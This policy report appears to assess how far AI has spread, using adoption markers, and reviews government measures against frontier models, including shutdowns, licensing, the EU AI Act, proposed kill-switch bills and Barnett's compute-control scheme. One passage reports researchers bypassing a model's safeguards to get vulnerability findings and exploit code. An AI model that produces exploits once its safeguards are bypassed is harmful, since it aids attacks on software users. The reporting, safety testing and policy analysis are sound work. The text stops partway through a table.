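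Figlio and Özek (2025), in *The Impact of Cellphone Bans in Schools on Student Outcomes*, studied the school phone ban that followed Florida's 2023 law. They used phone location data to compare the schools where pupils had used phones most before the ban with other schools in the same district. Test scores in the high-use schools rose by 0.6 percentile points relative to the others, and by 1.1 points by the spring of the second year. Unexcused absences also fell, which could account for nearly half of the gain in middle and high schools. But suspensions rose by 12% in the first year, and in-school suspensions of Black pupils rose by about 30%. The comparison probably understates the ban's benefits because both groups of schools had it, and the results come from only one district.

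Two national studies looked at phone pouches that staff lock in the morning and unlock at the end of the day. In *The Effects of School Phone Bans*, Allcott, Baron and colleagues (2026) found that the pouches greatly reduced phone use. Teachers estimated that the share of pupils using phones in class for personal reasons fell from 61% to 13%. Pupils' wellbeing fell by 0.2 standard deviations in the first year, but by the second year after that it was 0.16 standard deviations above its starting point. Average test scores barely changed, and the researchers ruled out a gain of more than 0.008 standard deviations. Scores rose slightly in high schools and fell slightly in middle schools.

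Burland, Carminucci and colleagues (2026) used individual pupils' scores in *Phone-Free Schools and Achievement Growth*, which makes small changes easier to detect. They found that pouches raised yearly progress by 0.0087 standard deviations, which they equate to one or two weeks of extra teaching. A gain of that size would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 50.3rd. Thomas Kane, one of the researchers, told Barshay that a pouch costs about $25, far less than tutoring.

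The two national estimates are very close for a single year but differ more for later years. If a gain of 0.01 built up every year, Allcott and colleagues should have found a larger average effect over three years than they did. The difference may come from the tests or the pupils' ages, and most schools haven't had pouches long enough to settle it. For now, the evidence supports a ban as a cheap way to get pupils off their phones in lessons. It gives little reason to expect much better grades, and the evidence on wellbeing is mixed.

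### Profit, habits and supervision

Having fewer companies to regulate makes a rule easier to supervise, but it doesn't make those companies willing to give up billions in app store commission. The EU had to persuade only two companies to open their app stores, and they have resisted for more than two years. The charger law covered many more manufacturers and met little resistance once it passed. Apple had much less to lose from a change of port, and a court or regulator can easily see whether a phone has the required one. Judging whether a fee for using a rival store is fair is much harder, and Apple could change its fees each time the Commission objected.

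School bans required the largest change in users' habits, and pupils mostly dislike them. Similar resistance doomed the seat-belt interlock of the 1970s, but drivers could disconnect it when alone in their cars, and they could vote. Most pupils can't vote, and schools already had staff in the room with authority over them, which made a ban practical for six or seven hours a day. Pupils have no comparable supervision for the rest of the day, which may be why the English pupils' total phone use hardly changed.

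Apple responded to the EU charger law by putting USB-C on iPhones worldwide, because making one version is cheaper than making two. Varying software by country costs very little, so Apple at first allowed rival app stores only in the EU. Japanese users got them in December 2025, when a law there required it.

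## Signals that frontier AI is entering its permeation stage

Cars, social media and smartphones had mostly finished spreading before anyone could say for certain which stage they had been in. Governments have to judge AI's stage while adoption is still rising.

Six measurements cover Moor's markers for the permeation stage reasonably well: how many people use AI each week, how many firms use it to produce what they sell, what a fixed level of capability costs, whether suppliers share technical standards, how many suppliers compete, and how much work stops when a service fails. Moor gave no thresholds, so this report proposes its own, and a reader could reasonably choose others. The thresholds for use start at 10% because studies of diffusion often begin measuring a technology's spread there.

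### People and firms

In early December 2026 OpenAI told reporters that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them paying, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg story. In February it had reported about 900 million weekly users and 59 million paying ones. Roughly 6 billion people use the internet, so ChatGPT alone reaches about a fifth of them each week. It probably passed the proposed threshold of a tenth in mid-2025.

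The counts come from a company that benefits from large ones, and adding other companies' counts to them would double-count people who use more than one service. Battelle (2026), in *Google Has Lapped ChatGPT. Now What?*, describes how Google built AI Mode, its own chatbot, into its main search service in 2026, and more than a billion people started using it almost overnight. Together, AI Mode and ChatGPT could have anywhere from 1.2 billion to over 2.2 billion users, depending on how many people use both. Many of AI Mode's users also never decided to adopt it, because it appeared when they used Google as usual.

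Growth has been uneven. ChatGPT took about five months to go from 900 million users to a billion, then added 200 million in two months (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*, 2026). Even OpenAI, which has the best data on its own users, had trouble forecasting this growth. It had meant to reach a billion by the end of 2025 and missed by seven months (Hess, *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users*, 2026).

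Comparisons with older services have the same fault as the famous list of times to 50 million users. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) puts Facebook's time to a billion users at six years. Facebook launched in February 2004 and announced a billion monthly users in October 2012, more than eight and a half years later. The six-year figure is correct only when counted from September 2006, when Facebook opened to the general public. ChatGPT was still much faster, at three years and eight months, but Facebook's early users included many people who had no smartphone or home broadband.

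Adoption by firms is harder to measure. *Every AI Adoption Number Is True* (Brown, 2026) compares three American measures from the end of 2025 that put adoption at 18%, 41% and 78%. The Census Bureau got 18% by counting every firm equally. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta got 78% by weighting firms by number of employees. The 41% was the share of workers who used generative AI in their jobs.

The Census Bureau surveys firms every two weeks, so its figures are the best guide to the trend, but it has changed the question twice. Until November 2025, it asked whether a firm had used AI in producing goods or services in the previous two weeks. The share saying yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10%, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026). The Bureau then began asking about use in any business function, and the share jumped to 17.3%. By early October 2026, it was 24.6%,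 according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the data by the consultancy Kent Applied. Later that month, the Bureau started asking about "Super Intelligence or SI" instead, to comply with an executive order. Willison (2026) wondered in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* whether the new name would change the answers.

The proposed threshold is 10% of all firms using AI to produce goods or services. The Bureau stopped asking firms about this use just as the share reached about 10%. The share using AI for any purpose has since grown by two-fifths, so production use has very probably passed the threshold.

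This curve was easy to misread a year earlier. In September 2025 a chart from the investment firm Apollo appeared to show AI use falling at large companies, from about 14% to 12%. Willison redrew it with newer data and found that, under the broader question, use at firms with at least 250 employees had risen from around 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October. The dip resembles the months in 2012 when American smartphone ownership seemed to have stalled at 45%. If use across all firms keeps growing by about eight percentage points a year, as it did from November 2025, half of them will use AI for something in late 2029, though this could happen much sooner if the curve is still getting steeper.

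Other measures are higher, mostly because of who is in the sample. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), an index from the corporate card company Ramp shows that more than half of all businesses pay for AI. But the index covers only firms whose spending Ramp can see, and it misses free tools and AI inside other software. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) presents the index alongside a survey by the consultancy McKinsey. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia.

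| Source | Sample | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | US firms, counted equally | AI in any business function in the past two weeks | 24.6% |
| Ramp | More than 85,000 US businesses | A payment for AI during the month | 55.9% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Nearly 6,000 executives in four countries | The firm actively uses AI | 69% |
| McKinsey | 1,719 respondents in 97 countries, 36% of them at organisations with revenue above $1 billion | Regular use in at least one function | Nearly 90% |

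### Price, standards and suppliers

AI prices are clearly falling, but the rate is hard to measure well. Suppliers charge by the token, a fragment of text that is usually a little shorter than a word. Stanford University's 2025 AI Index tracked the price of the cheapest model that could match GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, on a test of general knowledge. It fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024, about 280-fold. The research group Epoch AI found in 2025 that prices for reaching a fixed score had fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score.

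Either result far exceeds the proposed threshold, a halving in the price of a fixed level of capability within a year. But both results are old by the standards of the field, and the price per token doesn't alone determine the price of a job. If tokens become ten times cheaper but a model uses twenty times as many before it answers, the job costs twice as much. Some inputs are also getting more expensive. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a paper by Federal Reserve staff (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), found that the boom in data centres had pushed up the price of memory chips.

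A standard for connecting AI models to outside data and software has spread quickly. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published the Model Context Protocol in November 2024. OpenAI and Google adopted it in 2025, and that December Anthropic handed it to a new foundation under the Linux Foundation, which oversees shared software projects. The protocol therefore meets the proposed threshold that rival suppliers support an interface none of them controls. Institutions outside the AI industry now build for it too. The St. Louis Fed, for example, offers a connector for economic data on its website.

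There is much less agreement on what an AI model may do once connected than on how it connects. Rothschild, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *From Augmentation to Reconstruction*, argue that few firms keep their data in a form reliably usable by AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on someone's behalf. They add that firms lack routine ways to inspect what an agent did, limit its authority or decide who is liable when it makes a mistake.

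The proposed threshold for suppliers is that at least three sell models good enough to replace one another, and that customers do switch between them. Ramp's payment data are the best evidence of switching. OpenAI surged ahead among Ramp's customers in 2023 but levelled off after late 2025. Anthropic's growth accelerated sharply in early 2026, and by October more firms paid it than any other provider. xAI, the third company in the data, was far behind. The data don't cover the free tools through which many people use Google's models, so two companies dominate the market less than the data suggest.

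AI therefore narrowly meets this threshold. A market of three companies is competitive enough to bring prices down and still leaves a regulator with three control points. Under Moor's scheme, more suppliers would count as progress towards the power stage, but they would often leave a regulator worse off.

### Does work stop when AI fails?

Dependence has the worst data of the six markers. The proposed threshold is that a day-long outage would force at least one worker in ten to stop a substantial part of their job. Surveys tend to ask whether or how often people use AI, but seldom what they would do without it.

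Indirect evidence suggests that most workers would manage without AI. More than two-thirds of the executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed regularly used AI, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week, or about 4% of a 40-hour week. Nine in ten said AI had made no difference to employment or productivity at their firm over three years. In a Census Bureau survey in the winter of 2025–26, 95.7% of firms reported that AI had not changed their total employment in the past six months. Carollo and colleagues concluded that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, and the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) calls AI adoption at work "widespread but shallow".

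Hours of use can be a misleading measure of dependence. Someone who works on the fortieth floor may spend only four minutes a day in a lift but be unable to work without it. A better test is to take the service away, as Italy's data protection authority unintentionally did in spring 2023 when it had ChatGPT blocked for about four weeks. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. Italian output fell by around half in the first two working days and then recovered, while use of tools to bypass the block increased.

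The drop was striking for a four-month-old product. But some of those programmers probably lost the time looking for a way back in, and their quick recovery shows that they found one or remembered how to work without it. Programmers were also unusually early users. Rothschild and colleagues say that software development is one of the first fields where firms have begun to rebuild their work around AI, so a similar block would probably disrupt programming more now but still have little effect in most offices.

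Investment can entrench a technology before users depend on it, as happened with the space shuttle and nuclear power. Investment in data centres has climbed sharply, and Carollo and colleagues found that companies making AI models already account for a noticeable fraction of the American software industry's output. Owners of half-used data centres would fight a rule that prevented fuller use, even if no customers depended on them yet.

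### One technology at two stages

Nearly all of these figures describe AI in general, including free chatbots that run small or old models. Frontier AI, the most capable models at a given time, can be at a different stage. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations because it was unusually good at hacking. By Moor's markers, that model was still in its introduction stage, while ChatGPT was approaching a billion weekly users.

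It helps to treat a fixed capability, rather than AI as a whole, as the technology. Suppose a new model can do some dangerous job for $1,000, which few people would pay. If the price falls 9-fold a year, the slowest rate that Epoch AI found, the job costs about $12 after two years. At 40-fold a year, it costs 63 cents. By then the capability has gone from introduction to something near the power stage, while the frontier has moved on to a model that very few people can use. A government worried about how chatbots affect children faces a technology that is already common, but the window for governing the dangerous job starts to close when the first model can do it.

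A stage model may therefore not fit AI at all. The theory assumes that a technology stays recognisably the same after people adopt it. A Model T sold in 1920 was still a Model T in 1925, but companies replace the model behind a chatbot every few months, and most users neither choose the replacement nor notice it. A new model can reach hundreds of millions of people at once, without the slow introduction that Moor expected would give ethicists time to study it.

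One defence of the stage model is that people adopt the habit of asking a chatbot, and the habit persists as new versions replace old ones. Web browsers and phone operating systems also changed constantly as they spread, and their adoption curves were still meaningful. The defence works for dependence and organised interests, which build up around a service rather than a particular version of it.

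Frontier AI is a weaker fit for Collingridge's expectation that knowledge of a technology grows as it spreads. When a company replaces a model, some of what researchers learned about the old one stops being true, but the users, contracts and data centres stay. A government could then find AI as hard to control as a mature technology and as poorly understood as a new one. Fast replacement also means that a rule for new models can reach most users within months. This doesn't work for open-weight models, because anyone with a copy can keep running it for as long as they like.

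### Which curve is AI on?

Perez would object to drawing a separate curve for AI. In an essay for Project Syndicate, she argued that AI is a revolutionary technology but not a technological revolution, which she defines as a cluster of connected innovations, usually with a cheap input that every industry uses and a new infrastructure. AI depends on the internet, which depends on cheap microprocessors, so she places it inside the computing revolution that began in the 1970s. Her closest parallel is plastics, which arrived midway through the age of mass production. They spread to almost every industry and ruined several countries that exported natural materials, but the economy they entered already had oil and assembly lines.

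The advice that follows from Perez's model depends on which revolution AI belongs to. If AI began a new one around 2022, governments should expect a long boom and then a crash before they can do much. If AI is part of a revolution that is fifty years old, the time for new institutions has come, and Perez recommends regulating platforms to address known harms and turning finance towards the real economy.

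Battelle, in *Is AI the “Big Bang” or Merely a “Turning Point”?*, agrees with Perez and adds that AI may be the turning point at which people finally get the benefits of the internet. He notes that the industry's most vocal leaders instead describe AI as the start of a new age, and thinks this suits them because it helps them argue for deregulation. That motive may explain their claim, but it doesn't show that the claim is wrong.

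Perez's own definition gives some support to calling AI a new revolution. Machine reasoning sold by the token could be the cheap input, and data centres the infrastructure. She replies that AI rests on chips and the internet, but railways rested on coal and iron, and she still counts them as the core of a new revolution. A revolution in her sense also has to raise growth across the whole economy, which AI has not yet done. Carollo and colleagues found that AI has had only small effects on American productivity, and that the recent improvement probably owes more to causes that predate generative AI. Early railways and early computers would have failed the same test, so the question will stay open for some years.

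Other writers have built stage schemes specifically for AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, separates capability (what a system can do) from deployment (where people use it) and societal transformation. Rothschild and colleagues, all at Microsoft, describe augmentation, in which AI helps with single tasks; automation, in which it takes over routine ones; and reconstruction, in which firms redesign the whole process around it. They compare this with factories that replaced steam engines with electric motors but gained little until they rearranged the machines.

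| Scheme | What it tracks | Where AI is at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Moor | Users, cost, standard designs, social effects | Permeation for AI in general, introduction for some of the newest models |
| Perez | Investment and institutions across the economy | Midway through the computing revolution, in her view |
| Sarma and colleagues | The gap between what AI can do and what changes | Capability well ahead of deployment |
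| Rothschild and colleagues | How firms organise work | Mostly augmentation, with early reconstruction in coding |

The placings for Moor and for the RAND scheme are this report's own judgements.

The RAND scheme is the most useful of these for timing because different policy levers apply at its different stages. For example, a test before release acts on capability, while a licence for AI in hospitals acts on deployment. The scheme's evidence for a long gap between capability and deployment is weaker. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey in which AI researchers' median date was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task and 2116 for full automation of labour. They say the second date also depends on economic deployment. But respondents were told to consider feasibility, not adoption, for both questions, so the 69-year gap mainly shows how much a question's wording can change a forecast.

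### Could AI speed up its own spread?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but at a pace set more by people and organisations than by the models. In medicine, for example, even if AI finds promising drugs much faster, clinical trials still take years, and shortening them means reforming the institutions that run and approve them. They criticise both people who think superintelligence will remove such obstacles and people who treat the obstacles as permanent.

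The argument builds on *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay in which Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI with electricity and the internet. A reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, says that the essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true, and that it badly understates how much superintelligent AI would change. People's reasons for liking the essay don't show whether it is right. The serious disagreement is over whether AI will itself remove the delays that slowed the adoption of electricity.

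AI might spread through firms faster than electric motors did because it can help with its own adoption. People had to rearrange factories to make good use of motors, but an AI agent can write the software that connects a firm's old systems, clean up its data and train its staff. It can also fill in forms designed for people, so a firm can start using it without rebuilding everything first. And if AI does more of the research that improves AI, better models will arrive sooner.

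How much AI can speed up its own adoption depends on which steps cause the delay. Suppose a hospital needs 36 months to adopt an AI system, with 12 spent on technical work and 24 on trials, approvals and staff negotiations. If AI makes the technical work ten times faster, adoption takes 25.2 months, a saving of 30%. If the technical work had taken 24 months and the other steps 12, adoption would take 14.4 months, a saving of 60%. However good the AI gets, adoption can't take less time than the steps it doesn't speed up. So Kapoor and colleagues are right if most of the delay comes from things like trials and trust, and their opponents are right if most of it is work that an agent can do, or if institutions start letting agents do the rest.

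Current data fit Kapoor and colleagues' account fairly well. Firms' use of AI has been growing by percentage points a year, not doubling, and executives expected AI to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the next three years. Kapoor and colleagues also report that expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents produced when asked to do open-ended research. That evidence could soon be outdated, and they plan to repeat the test with newer models. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, accepts that the whole framework could fail after a break in the trend, for instance if AI begins to improve itself. Sarma and colleagues suggest that it would be a warning sign if AI substantially automated more than half of AI research. AI companies are in the best position to measure this, but may not want to share the result.

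New firms could also avoid the delays. A company that starts with agents has no old process to redesign, and Yotzov and colleagues found more AI use at younger firms. Rothschild and colleagues expect established companies to put off reconstruction until such a competitor forces them to act. If so, AI could spread slowly for years and then quickly, and a government could learn very little from the slow years about how much time it had left.

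Organisations' slowness to change is also less reassuring about misuse than about jobs, because it does little to limit harms such as hacking. A hospital needs committees and training before it changes how it works, but a criminal can use a model to break into computers without either.

### Where the markers disagree

| Marker | Proposed threshold for permeation | Latest evidence | Main weakness | Verdict for AI in general |
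|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10% of internet users each week | About 20% on ChatGPT alone (DoNews, December 2026) | The company's own count | Passed |
| Firms | 10% use AI in producing goods or services | About 10% in late 2025 (Tabarrok); 24.6% for any function by October 2026 (Kent Applied) | The Census Bureau changed the question | Very probably passed |
| Price | A fixed capability halves in price within a year | A fall of at least 9-fold a year (Epoch AI, 2025) | Old, and per token instead of per job | Passed |
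| Standards | Rivals support an interface that none of them controls | Model Context Protocol, under a foundation since December 2025 | Doesn't settle permissions or liability | Passed for connections only |
| Suppliers | Three comparable suppliers, and customers switch | Anthropic overtook OpenAI among Ramp's customers in 2026 (St. Louis Fed) | Misses free and built-in AI | Narrowly passed |
| Dependence | One worker in ten stops much of their job in a day-long outage | No direct measure; executives average 1.5 hours of use a week (Yotzov and colleagues) | Hours of use are a poor guide | Probably not passed, except in software |

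By most of these markers, AI in general has entered permeation, but some of its newest models have not. The largest gap is between how widely people use AI and how much they depend on it. In the United States in 1966, a household that lost its car often lost its way of getting to work. Most people who lost their chatbot for a week in December 2026 would be annoyed but would still get their work done. Interrupting or changing these services would therefore still cause much less disruption than a billion users would suggest. That disruption could grow a great deal without any new users if firms that already pay for AI rebuild their work around it, and user counts would not show the change.

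## What governments could still do about frontier AI, 2023 to 2026

A government can still realistically switch off a chatbot if most work would carry on without it. Italy switched one off within its own borders in 2023, and the United States switched one off worldwide in June 2026.

### Two shutdowns

Italy's data protection authority acted at the end of March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's launch, when the service had something like 100 million monthly users worldwide. It ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data because it saw no legal basis for training a model on so much personal information and because nothing kept young children off the service. OpenAI blocked Italian visitors, and the authority then listed the changes it wanted. OpenAI restored access on 28 April, after it had explained its use of data more clearly, given Europeans a form for objecting to training on their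 data, and asked Italians to confirm their age. OpenAI did not have to change the model. In December 2024 the authority fined OpenAI €15 million over the same complaints, and the company appealed.

The American order was much blunter. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of organisations that defend software against attack. Three days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an order under export control law. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order barred every foreign national from using either model, including people living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. The order gave no details of the security concern.

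Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon. They had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then ran the same test on other models. Several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same exploit, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, whose Kimi models are open-weight.

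Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The government let some American organisations back onto Mythos on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable returned the next day. The German broadcaster DW reported that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and cooperate with officials. According to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to export either model.

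The order worked within hours, but it probably didn't make anyone safer. If Anthropic's tests are right, a hacker who lost access to Fable could have done the same thing with Kimi. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, but the government has not published evidence against it.

Customers lost access for over two weeks. In the first hours of the shutdown, before anyone knew how short it would be, some observers expected greater harm. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, noted that Anthropic had just filed for a stock market listing and that the order might put investors off. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the industry, thought the order would push Chinese-born researchers to go home. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, compared it with the failed encryption controls of the 1990s. The comparison fits Fable poorly because Fable ran only on servers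 that Anthropic or its partners controlled. It fits Kimi much better, since anyone can copy Kimi, as they could copy PGP.

### Turning off a server, recalling a file

When someone uses a hosted model, their computer sends text to a data centre, where the supplier runs the model and returns an answer. The customer never receives the model, so the supplier can withdraw it from everyone by no longer answering requests, whether it has a thousand users or a billion. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also offered Fable through their cloud services, but a government still had only a handful of companies to instruct.

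This arrangement gives most power to the government of the country where the supplier is based. The US government could make Anthropic withdraw a model everywhere, and users abroad had no say in it. Italy could block access only for its own residents, some of whom soon found a way around the block.

An open-weight model is a file that anyone can download. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the weights of the leading open models at about one terabyte, which takes a little over two hours to copy over a one-gigabit connection. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, but running it takes only a few. After a release, the developer can delete its own copy and download sites can remove theirs, but nobody can find all the others. Anyone with a copy can run it without filters like the one Anthropic added to Fable, and can retrain it to remove much of the caution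 its developer built in.

Italy ran into this limit in January 2025, when the same authority ordered a block on DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot. The app disappeared from Italian app stores. But DeepSeek had released the weights of its newest model ten days earlier, so Italians could still download the model or use a copy that another company hosted.

After a model is released, governments can still forbid domestic companies to host it, prosecute people who commit crimes with it, and get software makers to fix the flaws it can find. These steps reduce the harm, but only a decision before release can keep the model file out of circulation.

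### Licensing without a licensing law

The June shutdown also changed how other companies launched their models. On 2 June President Trump had signed an executive order for a "voluntary framework", under which developers would show officials their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order said explicitly that it did not make licensing mandatory. Just Security, a law and policy website, pointed out that the president could not lawfully have required licences without a statute authorising them. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export control law against Anthropic.

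OpenAI took notice and, on 26 June, limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It received clearance for a broad launch on 8 July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, calls the administration's framework "voluntary" in name only. The think tank accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, but it objects to the secrecy, since the administration reportedly finished the framework in August but did not publish it. Officials could delay one company to help another, or give one political party early access before an election, and the public might never find out.

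The risk consultancy RANE (2026) warned that such restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals sell competing models. OpenAI said this kind of government access shouldn't become "the long-term default".

More than 900 million people were using ChatGPT each week by then, yet the government still delayed a major launch by requesting it. It could do so because only a few companies build frontier models, and they had all just seen what happened to Anthropic. In October the White House set up a Super Intelligence Force, which, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026), is under the Director of National Intelligence. By December it had given frontier developers until the end of the year to hire outside safety auditors.

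### Europe postpones half of its rules

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, more than three years after the European Commission proposed it. Its bans on a few practices, such as social scoring, started in February 2025. Duties for general-purpose models followed that August, but the Commission's AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

The EU AI Office now has considerable powers. The European Commission lists requests for information, access to a model for testing, orders to reduce risks, and requests to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The law firm Wilson Sonsini gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher. The AI Office prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the Commission can also make a company's promises legally binding.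 The Commission has already done this under the Digital Services Act, with TikTok's promise to withdraw the TikTok Lite rewards. A recall could work well for a hosted model, but for an open-weight model it would affect little beyond the official download page.

The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI in areas such as hiring, education and border control. Most were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. The law postponing them was published on 24 July, nine days before that deadline, according to Cooley, another law firm. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules. The official reason, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, was to have the necessary standards and guidance in place first. The heads of more than 40 European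 companies had also asked for a two-year pause in July 2025.

The number of companies that have to comply explains the postponement better than wide adoption does. A few developers can discuss their duties with the AI Office one at a time, but thousands of employers, schools and suppliers need written standards to know what the law requires. Wide adoption is a poor explanation because the rules for models went ahead, even though they cover chatbots, the most popular form of AI.

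### The bills before Congress

Representative Scott Peters said in a July statement supporting the FRONTIER Act, released by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, that "the window to get AI policy right is closing." Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI since then. By 17 September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). A Senate draft that month would have let the federal government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

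The three main proposals in December would leave stronger state laws in place. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The table follows the comparison in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

| Proposal | Who tests the models | What else it would do |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Set binding safety standards, make developers liable for models' unintended actions against others, and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow |
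| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Require approval before each release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | Set up evaluations without binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act is the only one with a Republican backer, Celeste Maloy of Utah. Maloy says companies should show "they've done their homework" before wide release (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The emergency power to halt a model would take effect almost at once, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in spring 2027, they would start in autumn 2028. Hashim calls this delay the bill's biggest problem. The delay would also give a new regulator time to hire staff and develop tests, which is what Dickinson and Frazier wanted from sunrise clauses.

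A narrower bill from July would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). Anthropic showed in June that it could already do this for a hosted model, so the requirement would probably matter most for agents that run for days with little supervision. The requirement is close to Collingridge's advice to build technologies so that people can correct them later. The Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee has said he supports a kill switch.

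The next table applies the lever test to the measures that governments have used or enacted.

| Measure | AI use at the time | Result | Who paid | Later history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian suspension of ChatGPT, 2023 | About 100 million monthly ChatGPT users worldwide | Better notices and an age question; same model | OpenAI and Italian users | Lifted after four weeks |
| US export controls on Fable and Mythos, 2026 | Over 900 million weekly ChatGPT users; the controlled models were three days old | Worldwide withdrawal, then a stronger filter | Anthropic and its customers | Lifted after 18 days |
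| US pre-release access, 2026 | The same | OpenAI delayed a broad launch | Developers and waiting customers | Continuing, with unpublished rules |
| EU rules for general-purpose models, 2024 | About 200 million weekly ChatGPT users | Enforceable since August 2026 | Developers | In force |
| EU rules for high-risk uses, 2024 | 13.5% of EU firms with at least ten workers | Not yet in effect | Suppliers and users of those systems | Postponed by 12 to 16 months |

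### Money and public opinion

Carmakers and dealers defeated Cincinnati's speed governor partly because they were organised and their opponents were not. AI companies have been organising quickly. OpenAI spent $260,000 lobbying the federal government in 2023, $1.76 million in 2024 and about $3 million in 2025. Meta spent roughly $26 million in 2025, though its lobbying covered many subjects besides AI.

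Election spending is much larger. Leading the Future, a group of political committees that opposes strict rules and wants a single national standard in place of state laws, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Meta planned to put $65 million into state elections. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour safeguards. That is about a tenth of the other two sums combined, a smaller share than in Cincinnati, where the losing side raised about a fifth as much as the winners. The AI figures date from early in the campaign and leave out Public First Action's other donors, so the final gap may have been smaller. Hashim and colleagues expect spending in the 2028 election to be far higher than in the 2026 midterms.

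The industry is also less united than the car business was. In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including some chief executives, asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI research done by AI, according to Rep. Whitesides's office. Anthropic said on the day of the June shutdown that the government should be able to block unsafe models, provided a statute set out a fair process.

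Most voters want more regulation. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI and 74% didn't trust the leaders of AI companies. But "guardrails" can mean almost anything, and respondents didn't have to accept any trade-offs to say they wanted them. Many of the people who voted against requiring speed governors on cars in Cincinnati probably wanted safer streets too. A better test will come after January, when Democrats take control of both chambers and members have to vote on specific rules that some donors dislike. Thomas Massie, a departing Republican, predicted that Congress would never "bite the hand that feeds it".

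### Barnett's closing window

Peter Barnett's *The Closing Window* is the most detailed attempt so far to list the ways governments could lose control of AI development. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, which has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. He wants the major governments to remain able to restrict frontier development enough if they come to believe that continuing it is too dangerous, even if they don't restrict it now.

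Barnett has in mind a ban on training runs above a set amount of computing power (compute). To enforce it, governments would track newly made AI chips, gather large clusters of chips into data centres that inspectors could monitor, and restrict research that lets people train stronger models with less compute. Rival countries would check one another's compliance. People could keep using existing models, because Barnett considers these safe enough, and that would make the scheme easier for the public to accept.

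The scheme is meant to stop anyone from training what Barnett calls a catastrophically dangerous model. The term covers a model that could cause a catastrophe itself, one that could substantially help build such a model, and one that somebody could modify to do either. Barnett sorts 15 pathways to losing the option into four groups and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult | Reversible |
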